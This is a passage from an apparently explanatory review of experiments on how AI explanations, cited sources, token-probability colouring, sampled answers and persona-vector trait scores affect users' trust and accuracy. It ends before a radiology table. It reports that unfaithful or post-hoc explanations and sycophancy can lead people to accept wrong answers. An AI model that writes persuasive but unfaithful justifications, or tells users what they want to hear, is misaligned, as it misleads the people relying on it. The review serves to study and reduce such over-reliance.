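That starting figure is so high because Kim and colleagues chose hard questions. They wrote 32 questions from two children's books of surprising facts, had 50 people answer them without help, and kept 12 that fewer than half got right. Most people therefore leaned towards the wrong answer before they saw Theta's response. Participants didn't answer on their own first, so some of their agreement with wrong answers may be mistakes they would have made anyway. On questions where people usually guess right, a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could do more damage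 than it did here.

Explanations also made people more confident and less inclined to ask questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised people's average confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%, and in a real conversation that question might have revealed the error.

Written explanations may appeal to readers partly because readers mistake them for accounts of how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them thought its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Readers are unlikely to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. According to Palod and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people who saw only one response trusted it equally whether its explanation was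 genuine or unfaithful.

### Sources as something to check

Sources alone raised agreement with Theta's right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with its wrong answers by 10. A useful aid should do both, and explanations alone did not.

Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could have. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Even after clicking, people gave the wrong answer in 63% of these cases, although the sources were relevant and mostly accurate.

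Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% back to 76.9%, undoing most of the sources' benefit. People may see less need to check an explanation that satisfies them. They clicked on the sources slightly less often when there was an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance.

Whether designers should leave the explanation out depends partly on how accurate the model is. If people kept accepting answers at the rates in the table, they would get the most answers right with sources alone only if the model was right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate model, they would do better with both sources and an explanation, because they would accept more of the model's right answers.

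The benefit also depends on the quality of the sources. Kim and colleagues cite research that found AI search engines often make statements their sources don't support. Many people would not notice, since they don't open the links. Some participants said an answer seemed more credible just because it had sources, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had none. A list of irrelevant links could therefore persuade people without giving them anything useful to check, as an unsupported explanation can.

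*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) studied sources in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and the model then writes an answer from them. Crowd workers saw two answers to the same question, one designed to be better. The better answer drew on relevant passages that covered the topic well, while the weaker one covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory alone. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then saw the pair again with explanations of where each answer came from, which passage supported each claim, or what the answer left out.

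Without explanations, people trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons. With explanations, they did so in 165, which left 45% in which they did not. The explanations were always true and often stated the weaker answer's fault outright, such as its lack of a traceable origin. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to accurate warnings, but not whether they can judge an ordinary explanation that a model writes to defend its answer.

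The number of comparisons also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only 21 people took part, and six of them provided 180 of the 300 comparisons. No group saw the same pair twice without explanations, so some people may have changed their answer because they felt they were expected to when asked a second time.

The workers' comments suggest why the effect was not larger. Several preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others ignored the sources when the question was a matter of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. That is reasonable, because a source can't settle such a question. So workers who preferred the weaker answer had not always missed its faults.

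*PaperTrail* splits a model's answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims, then marks unsupported claims in the answer and claims from the papers that the answer omits. Compared with ordinary citations, the system lowered researchers' trust but did not significantly change their reliance.

The study measured reliance by counting the characters people changed in the model's draft. This count can't distinguish someone who checked a correct sentence and left it alone from someone who never checked it. Still, the participants' comments support the simpler interpretation that they were short of time and found the interface cluttered. Being less trusting did not help them much if acting on their doubts took more effort than they could spare.

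### Explanations that contradict themselves

Readers don't need to open a link to catch a mistake if the explanation reveals it. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. Another was that skin contains more water than the lungs, but the explanation gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

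Kim and colleagues found such contradictions in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. Consistent explanations therefore made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while contradictory ones did not and may have made them slightly less likely to.

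This evidence has a weakness that the results for sources don't share, because ChatGPT produced the contradictions by accident and the researchers could not assign them to questions at random. People may have been more willing to disagree with Theta on the three affected questions even without the contradictions. A better test would give everyone the same wrong answer and vary only whether the explanation contradicted it.

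The 69.7% figure is more worrying because these contradictions were in short paragraphs and took no specialist knowledge to spot, yet most people accepted the answer anyway. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight contradictions. This could help with the Brazil example, but not with an explanation that is wrong but consistent.

### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

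In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, the 125 participants had almost no way to check an answer. Of the five groups of 25, one saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation, which was either the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification that argued only for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. The table shows which answers the participants accepted.

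| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in points | Accepted answers that were wrong (false trust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

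Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications are persuasive but not informative, because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The table doesn't support this for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones essentially unchanged. The introduction also states that traces and one-sided justifications increased false trust, but the group that saw only the answer had the highest rate of false trust. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge a bare answer. That may well be true, but it implies that the other groups learned something from the text they read.

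The paper also overstates its claim about two-sided arguments. It describes them as the only explanations that led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, but in the table the summary did this too. The one-sided justification fits the paper's account best, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though much more for the right ones.

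None of these differences is very certain. The results come without significance tests or confidence intervals, and each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. If every judgment were independent, a gap between two groups would have to be about 13 or 14 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. The trace's effect on right answers is barely larger than that. The two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, well below the threshold. Judgments by the same person are not independent, so the true threshold is probably higher.

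If the rates are accurate, the best type of explanation depends on how often the model is right. When half the answers were right, readers judged them equally accurately with the trace and with the two-sided arguments. If the model were right 90% of the time, readers would judge about 72% of its answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided arguments. If it were right 20% of the time, they would judge 52% correctly with the trace and 56% with the two-sided arguments.

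The group that read two-sided arguments accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as the group that saw only the answer, but they accepted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. This suggests that the arguments didn't simply make people more suspicious. We would expect this result if readers weighed the arguments, though with groups this small it could also be luck.

Some of the arguments were not very useful. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the model had solved a calculus problem correctly. The argument against its answer listed ways such a calculation could go wrong, including a misapplied symmetry rule and a wrong sign, but identified no actual error. Readers who can follow the calculation can dismiss this argument, but to others it may look as serious as a real objection.

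The results for different readers partly fit this explanation. Among people who thought they might solve a problem with more time, accuracy was highest with two-sided arguments, at 64.0% compared with 47.4% for the answer alone. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, accuracy was slightly higher with the trace (58.9%) than with two-sided arguments (56.7%). These subgroups are even smaller, so their results suggest a future experiment more than they support a conclusion.

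### The feeling of having understood

After each problem, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications and 56.5% of the traces. The justifications, which participants found most helpful, had played no part in producing the answers, because a different model wrote them afterward.

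People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The published figures imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with about 56% of the others. Readers therefore gave a trace's apparent helpfulness more weight than its weak link to correctness justified.

If confused traces are somewhat more common when the answer is wrong, a model that learns to write clearer explanations could remove even this weak signal by making wrong answers look like right ones. Trace summaries in existing products may also do this, although the experiment doesn't show it, since people accepted slightly fewer wrong answers with summaries than with full traces.

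### Longer explanations

Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favoured longer and more detailed explanations. Developers often train models on which answers people prefer, so this preference may lead models to write more than is useful. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations.

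Length can't be the only thing that persuades people. In the experiment with exam problems, the summaries and the one-sided justifications were both limited to 250 words, but people accepted 58.5% of answers with the summaries and 66.0% with the justifications. The two-sided texts could have up to 250 words for each side, and people accepted 57.3% of answers with them. Full traces had no such limit, and people accepted 64.5%.

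What the text argued for therefore seems to have mattered more than its length. But the texts also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of length alone. To measure that, researchers would have to add sentences that contain no new reasons and see whether people accept more answers. If acceptance rose equally for right and wrong answers, the extra words would be persuading people without helping them tell which answers are right.

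### A case where explanations helped

The most favourable result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In its logic questions, test-takers might, for example, pick the conclusion that follows from a short argument. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right.

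One group of 20 students saw only the model's answer, and a second group also saw the model's explanation. A third group saw explanations that an earlier research team had based on a commercial preparation guide. The table shows how often the students chose the right option.

| What students saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
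| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

Students who saw the model's explanations scored higher than the model, which was right 60% of the time. The other two groups would have scored higher by accepting every answer the model gave. Unlike in the experiment with Theta, the explanations helped when the model was wrong, raising the share of students who found the right option from 27.5% to 47.5%. Finding the right option is a stricter measure than rejecting the wrong answer, because a student could reject it and still choose another wrong option.

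Accuracy rose by 24 percentage points overall, mostly because students accepted more of the model's right answers (16 points) and less because they corrected its wrong ones (8 points). Even in the best group, students left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Each group had only 20 students, and the group without explanations did poorly, which makes the improvement look larger. No group answered the questions without help, so we don't know how difficult the students would have found them. The paper also gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers. Different outcomes are very unlikely to produce identical values, so one is probably a copying error. The separate comparisons between pairs of groups do support the advantage in overall accuracy.

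### Why the results differ

The readers who benefited most from explanations were the ones who could test them. An LSAT question contains nearly everything a reader needs to answer it, so if an explanation claims that an option contradicts the argument, a student can reread the argument and check. Rereading a question about the population of Brazil doesn't help anyone check the answer, and Palod and colleagues chose problems that their participants couldn't work out.

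Cohen and colleagues also used a different form of explanation, asking ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, including those it had not chosen. Students could therefore compare the case for the model's answer with an account of the alternatives, which a one-sided justification does not allow. If this comparison helped, that would fit the experiment with exam problems, where there was a hint of a benefit from two-sided arguments.

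Payment may have contributed. Cohen and colleagues paid 10 shekels for each right answer, while Kim and colleagues paid everyone a flat $3.75. But Palod and colleagues also paid for correct judgments, and their participants did not improve nearly as much.

Cohen and colleagues provide further evidence that payment isn't the main reason. They used the same payment scheme in two studies in which students chose the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In one study, 27 students answered before seeing any help, again after seeing a model's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. Some of the explanations were heatmaps, so this result does not isolate the effect of text.

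In the other puzzle study, a separate group of 20 students saw written explanations. They agreed with the model on 84.2% of the puzzles it got right, but found the right answer on only 16.2% of those it got wrong. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of students who saw only the model's answer.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit LSAT arguments better than shape puzzles, because a student has to turn a sentence about shapes back into a picture before checking it. The explanations for the shape puzzles may also have been worse. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote them, and it had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to supply the numbers. They acknowledge that the studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

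The ability to check seems the most likely reason, since it accounts for the LSAT result, the puzzles and the exam problems. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving students the same LSAT questions and showing some of them an explanation of every option and others an explanation of only the chosen one. They could also take the argument away from some students after a first reading. If the benefit comes from checking, it should be smaller for these students, because they can't reread the argument.

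### In conversation

People who use a chatbot can ask for more reasons, challenge an answer or request a source, which might help them find errors. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and their study provides a small amount of direct evidence on whether it does. The real conversations that Biswas and Lin examined can't show this.

Each person had three questions to answer. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They then tried the same questions again with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling the model it was mistaken. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. In two of those three, ChatGPT had given the right answer on the second attempt. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

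More conversation therefore raised people's confidence more often than it corrected their answers, although a study of 16 people can only suggest that this is common. Sources seemed more useful than further explanation. In one case, ChatGPT assumed the wrong size for a Go board in a problem about doubling grains of rice on each square. The participant first accepted its answer, then noticed the mistake after looking at a source. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked a source in 7 of those cases.

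## How word highlights, probabilities and internal readings change trust

Written explanations use ordinary language, but technical methods produce coloured words, probabilities and scores computed from activations. People without training have to work out what these mean before they can use them to judge an answer. In experiments, people have mostly liked such displays, but there is much less evidence that the displays help them catch the model's mistakes.

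### Highlighted words

In one early experiment with highlighted words, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with a classifier's predictions and explanations. But the classifier alone was right 87.0% of the time, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, so people would have done better to accept every prediction. When a classifier is more accurate than the people using it, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by making them more likely to accept its predictions.

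One study deliberately used book and beer reviews on which a classifier was about as accurate as people. Each participant judged whether 50 reviews were positive or negative, and the classifier judged 42 of them correctly. Everyone who had the classifier's help saw its prediction and its confidence. Some also saw highlights on the words that LIME scored as most important to the prediction. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without help, 89% with the prediction and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added. The highlights made no significant difference on either set of reviews.

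The beer result combines two opposite effects. Highlights raised accuracy when the classifier was right and lowered it when the classifier was wrong, as we would expect if they only made predictions more convincing. But on the book reviews, people with highlights did 5% better when the classifier was wrong. Most people could judge the reviews it misclassified correctly without help, and participants were told after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned from these obvious mistakes to rely on the classifier less.

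The researchers also tried highlighting the words that counted against a prediction, but only when the classifier's confidence was below its median. People then agreed less often with the uncertain predictions, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, even when a researcher picked the phrases by hand. The highlights may have added little because people could already use the confidence score to decide which predictions to check. Seven of the classifier's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence.

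This classifier chose between two labels. Much less evidence exists about attributions for generated text. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets people choose whether to score words, sentences or other passages. In its user study, participants rated explanations that people had made with the tool as the most helpful in 64% of comparisons. These ratings don't measure whether anyone accepted fewer wrong answers.

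Experiments that show lay readers an attribution for a single next-token prediction seem to be even rarer, and there may be none. Yin and Neubig's experiment with GPT-2 came close, but its participants were specialists who had to predict the model's choice, not decide whether to trust it. This gap may exist partly because people seldom need to trust a single token.

### What a token's probability measures

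Software can also colour each word of an answer by how probable it was when the model wrote it. This requires no attribution method, because the network computes a probability for every token anyway. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, convert these probabilities into one score per word. If a word consists of $m$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$, its uncertainty is

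$$u=1-\exp\!\left(\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log p_k\right)$$

A word of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 gets an uncertainty of 26%, which is one minus the geometric mean of those probabilities. Words with higher uncertainty have a darker red background. But the probability of the whole word was 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.41, so the averaging makes words of several tokens look more certain than they were.

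Probability scores reflect how likely the model was to write a word, not whether the word is correct. If a mistake is common in the training data, the wrong word can be the most probable.

The earlier text may also already be false. Suppose a model wrongly writes that a poet came from San Francisco. "San" might have a probability of 0.3, but "Francisco" might then have a probability of 0.95, so the display would mark only the first word of the mistake. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found this pattern across models. The first token of a made-up passage had higher entropy than the later ones, meaning the model spread its probability more evenly over the alternatives.

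Conversely, an improbable word can be right. In the Mary and John sentence, many other words could come next, so a display of raw probabilities would probably colour "Mary" as doubtful, even though GPT-2 small gives it a much higher probability than "John". *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) addresses this with a score that leaves out uncertainty about which claim to make and how to word it. On generated biographies, the score did better than existing ones for seven models and four languages.

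Raw probabilities still carry some information about errors. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites research on code completion in which tokens with high uncertainty were significantly more likely to be wrong.

### Colouring the uncertain words

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether readers can use this information by having 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four of them. The participants had university degrees but no medical jobs, and they could open links in the model's answers or search the web. One group saw only the model's answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or coloured words. The confidence ratings in the table are out of 5.

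| What people saw | Agreed with the model | Final answers right | Confidence in the model's answer | Confidence in own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.4% | 65.7% | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 3.50 | 4.09 |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.44 | 3.96 |
| Coloured words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 3.62 | 4.16 |

People who saw coloured words agreed with the model significantly more often, but their final answers were no more accurate. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the model was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. A table in the same paper gives somewhat different figures, with a larger rise for wrong answers, from 47.2% to 58.3%. Sensitivity ($d'$), which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.90 to 1.02 on the first set of figures and fell from 0.99 to 0.97 on the second, so there is no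 good evidence that the colours helped them do this.

None of the displays significantly changed how long people took or how much they said they trusted the model afterwards, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the increase in agreement.

The coloured words may have had this effect because most words in a fluent answer are highly probable, so a few red words can make the rest look safe. Villavicencio and colleagues also note that models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident, and their study did not exclude wrong answers with low uncertainty. Some participants used the colours as intended, to decide what to check.

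Showing people scores for each step led them to check less. They clicked a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw only the answer, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The researchers suggest that people used the display to judge the answer's reliability instead of looking elsewhere. Accuracy did not rise, which suggests that the display was no better a guide than the outside sources.

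The experiment can't isolate the effect of showing uncertainty in more detail, because the displays also got their scores in different ways. The colours were based on token probabilities, while the other two displays started from numbers the model wrote when asked for its uncertainty. The researchers defend this as realistic, since different levels of detail require different methods. Wording can also matter. They cite an earlier experiment in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

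### Several answers to the same question

A model that samples its tokens could have given a different answer, but you can't see this from a single response. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) drew new tokens at different points in a text. At some points, including some punctuation marks, a different token led to a very different outcome. The display of coloured words leaves out punctuation marks.

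Showing people several complete answers to the same question lets them see how a model's answers vary. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested the effect of this on 19 people from a university, nearly all of them students. Each person considered one question three times: with one answer from GPT-4, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which matching colours marked similar passages. The questionnaires showed no significant differences in trust, mental workload or how human the model seemed.

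The experiment could easily have missed an effect, because only four or five participants saw each question, and they saw it repeatedly. The researchers do not report whether people found more errors or how long they took. Participants had up to two minutes for one answer and up to four minutes for ten uncoloured answers.

Their interviews are more informative. One question was a riddle about which of three women has an elder brother. A participant would have been inclined to trust a single answer, but decided after seeing several conflicting ones that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Others treated consistency as proof. A participant who saw the model give the same main answer each time about the density of Jupiter and Saturn would not even have checked Google. Another, who had asked about the inventor of the lightbulb, took the differences between answers as a sign that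 the model knew a lot.

Agreement between samples shows how strongly the model favours an answer, but not whether the answer is correct. In the example that Swoopes and colleagues published, the solution to the riddle is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers begin by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time, and a reader samples ten answers. At least one will differ from the wrong answer in about 89% of cases, which may warn the reader, but most of the ten will still give the wrong answer in about 97%. If the model gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, all ten will agree on it in about 90% of cases. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but agreement reassured some of these participants more than it should have.

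### Trait scores from the model's activations

Few ordinary users have seen readings of a model's activations. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a display of these readings for people who design their own chatbots. The designer writes a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The display predicts how strongly the chatbot will show traits such as empathy or sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

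The predictions use persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that each represent a trait. For each trait, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts and 40 questions. For empathy, one prompt might ask for compassion and its opposite for detachment, and a question might concern a friend who has lost their job. Llama-3.2-3B, the small model behind the chatbots, answered every question under every prompt, for a total of 400 responses. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each response showed the trait, and the researchers discarded those that didn't fit their prompt. They then averaged the activations of the remaining responses on each side and took the difference:

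$$b=\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-},\qquad s=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here $\bar h_{+}$ is the average for responses with the trait, $\bar h_{-}$ is the average for responses with the opposite trait, and $b$ is the persona vector. The vector $a$ is the activation at the last token of the user's system prompt, and the score $s$ measures how far $a$ extends in the direction of $b$.

In an invented example with two dimensions, the average activation is (5, 4) for empathetic responses and (1, 1) for detached ones. The persona vector is the difference, (4, 3), which has length 5. A system prompt with activation (2, 1) then scores (8 + 3)/5 = 2.2, but the average detached response scores (4 + 3)/5 = 1.4, which is also positive. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that zero is neutral. Yet the display rescales scores by the most extreme ones the researchers obtained from test prompts, and shows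 every positive score as empathetic and every negative one as unempathetic.

To test the scores, the researchers had Haiku write 25 new system prompts for each trait, covering five intended levels. The intended level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores ($R^2$) for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same test to choose which layer to read. They show only that the scores follow the level requested in the prompt, not that a chatbot with a high hallucination score makes more things up in conversation.

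In the user study, 80 people each designed a chatbot for emotional support, predicted its traits and could talk to it for ten minutes. Before the conversation, 42 of them saw its trait scores in a circular chart. People's predictions correlated with the scores but differed significantly from them on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. For example, people expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated.

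Karny and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably anticipate how their chatbots will behave. But they compared people's predictions with the display's scores, not with what the chatbots did, so some of the errors may be in the scores. This is especially likely for factual accuracy, which the display measures with the same weak vector it uses for hallucination.

### Whether the extra trust was warranted

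After the conversation, people who had seen the chart reported more trust in their chatbot than those who had not (5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13, $p=0.042$). They rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. Yet they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, they wrote about as many versions of their system prompt (1.64 on average compared with 1.58), and their final chatbots had similar trait scores.

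Even the increase in trust is uncertain. The group that saw the chart already reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups ($p=0.437$). Of the ten comparisons of the questionnaire results, only the difference in trust afterwards was significant, so it could be due to chance.

If the chart did raise trust, there is little reason to think the extra trust was warranted. According to the causal test by Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, warranted trust depends on how well the model does what people trust it to do. The two groups had designed similar chatbots, so a difference in quality probably doesn't explain the difference in trust. The group without the chart may have trusted its chatbots too little, but the experiment did not measure how much trust the chatbots deserved.

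One participant's comment suggests that the chart can be useful. This person had asked for honesty, saw in the chart that the chatbot did not prioritise it, and then received false information. Researchers could test whether such warnings are common by showing some people a chart for a different chatbot. If their trust rose as much as that of people shown the correct chart, the rise would not depend on what the chart showed about their own chatbot.

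Karny and colleagues describe an earlier dashboard by Chen and colleagues (2024) that uses linear probes to read a user's demographic characteristics from the model's activations and lets the user view and change these readings. They report that the dashboard improved transparency and users' experience, but these results don't show whether people trusted the right answers.

In principle, though, users can check such readings more easily than trait scores. They know their own age, so they would notice if the dashboard got it wrong, but they have no independent measure of a chatbot's sycophancy. As with any probe, a correct reading would not prove that the model uses the information, but users could test this by changing the reading and seeing whether the advice changes.

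### Captions for explanation charts

A language model can explain charts that people find hard to read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts from methods such as SHAP and LIME, each with and without a caption by GPT-5.6 Sol. The charts explained predictions such as a patient's risk of death or a fault in a circuit board. On five-point scales, the captions raised agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

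The experiment did not measure whether people made correct decisions, read the charts correctly, could spot a wrong prediction or would act on one. Truss and colleagues found that the rise in perceived understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust, but they accept that this perceived understanding could be real or illusory. Although each caption had six parts, people spent only about 5% longer on pages with captions, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the captions or read them instead of studying the charts.

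The captions also did more than explain how to read a chart, because GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to present each chart as a decision support tool and mention relevant improvements in accuracy. According to the circuit board's caption, such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That may be a good reason to trust the heatmaps, but it doesn't help anyone interpret this one. The circuit board also had the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points. A fairer test would show these accuracy figures with and without the caption.

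Only one of the seven charts highlighted words in a text, a biography from which a model had predicted the person's job. The caption raised perceived understanding of this chart by 0.19 points, but the 0.14-point rise in trust was not significant. This chart had the highest overall ratings for understanding, so a caption may have had less to add.

A caption can also accurately describe a chart that misrepresents the model. If an attribution credits the wrong word, a clear caption may make the mistake more convincing. Truss and colleagues recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses. Those tests should include some charts that misrepresent the model.

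## Expert readers in medicine, and explanations in driving

Lay readers benefited most from explanations they could check. Physicians know enough to check many medical explanations, so they should be better at catching a model's mistakes. But Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that clinicians and other domain experts often know little about the statistical assumptions behind a model. A physician may therefore spot a false statement about a patient but misread what an explanation shows about the model.

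### Three ways to explain a diagnosis

Atakishiyev and colleagues compare three kinds of explanation on medical texts. In one example from 2024, ChatGPT was asked to summarise the evidence in a radiology report and say whether the patient had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. It answered yes, citing a loss of folds and slight thickening at the end of the small intestine, and a similar patch further up. It added that the lack of inflammation nearby fitted a chronic condition.

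A specialist can check whether the report contains these findings and whether they suggest Crohn's disease. But the model wrote "yes" before the evidence, so the evidence is a post-hoc justification. The remark about inflammation is a reason for caution, because the model might also have cited inflammation as evidence if the report had mentioned it.

Atakishiyev and colleagues also used LIME, which fits a simple function to a model's outputs on altered texts, to explain a BERT classifier's prediction for a chest X-ray report. The report said there was no pleural effusion, no pneumothorax and no sign of pneumonia. LIME ranked "no" as the word that contributed most to the prediction of no abnormality. A physician may find this reasonable, because "no" rules out the diseases the report names, but a classifier that merely counted the word could get a similar explanation and might misclassify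 a report that says "no improvement in the pneumonia". A physician is well placed to think of that sentence, but someone has to run the classifier on it to see whether it makes this mistake.

The remaining method, rationale extraction, builds the explanation into the model. One network, $g$, reads the whole report $x$ and selects some of its words. A second network, $f$, predicts the diagnosis from those words alone:

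$$m=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(m\odot x)$$

Here $m$ has a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word, and $m\odot x$ is the report with only the selected words. Developers train the two networks together using only the correct diagnosis for each report, so nobody has to mark the important words in advance.

The second network receives only the selected words, so the other words can affect its prediction only by affecting the selection. But the first network processes the full report, so Atakishiyev and colleagues go too far in saying that the selected words are guaranteed to be the true reason for the decision. Suppose the first network learned to select "ileum" whenever the report suggests Crohn's disease and "spleen" whenever it doesn't. The second network could then give the right answer from a single word, but the first network would have made the diagnosis, and the findings behind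 it would be missing from the explanation. Even when the selected words look sensible, the method doesn't explain why the first network chose them or how the second one used them. It also requires a purpose-built classifier, so it can't explain an answer from an existing chatbot.

### Follow-up questions about traffic scenes

For their driving example, Atakishiyev and colleagues used Video-LLaMA2, a language model that also accepts video. They chose four scenes from a collection of driving videos, asked the model to describe each one, and then asked causal, contrastive and counterfactual follow-up questions. The model's answers were correct for three scenes. For the other, its first explanation was wrong and it could not answer a contrastive question.

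They argue that an explanation is faithful if the model also answers such follow-up questions correctly. But correct answers only show that the model has learned about traffic. Suppose a model's explanation is that a car stopped because the light was red, and it then correctly answers that the car would have continued if the light had been green. Any model that has learned how traffic lights work could give the second answer, even if its first answer depended on the brake lights of the car ahead. Testing faithfulness would require changing the light in the video and checking whether the explanation changed. A wrong answer doesn't prove unfaithfulness either, because the explanation may accurately reflect the model's misreading of the scene.

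Video-LLaMA2 also only described recordings and did not drive, so its answers could not explain why a self-driving car braked. The follow-up questions are still a useful check on whether a model has understood a scene, though four chosen scenes are too few to show how often the model succeeds.

Neither case study measured anyone's trust. No physicians judged the medical explanations, and no passengers heard the answers about traffic.

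### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) did test expert readers in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without a language model. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in, so the error rate differed between the forms.

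The table shows how often GPT-4 was right, how often the radiologists accepted its diagnosis, and how much more accurate they were than the group without help. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. For the ranked list, GPT-4's accuracy and the acceptance rate refer to the first diagnosis.

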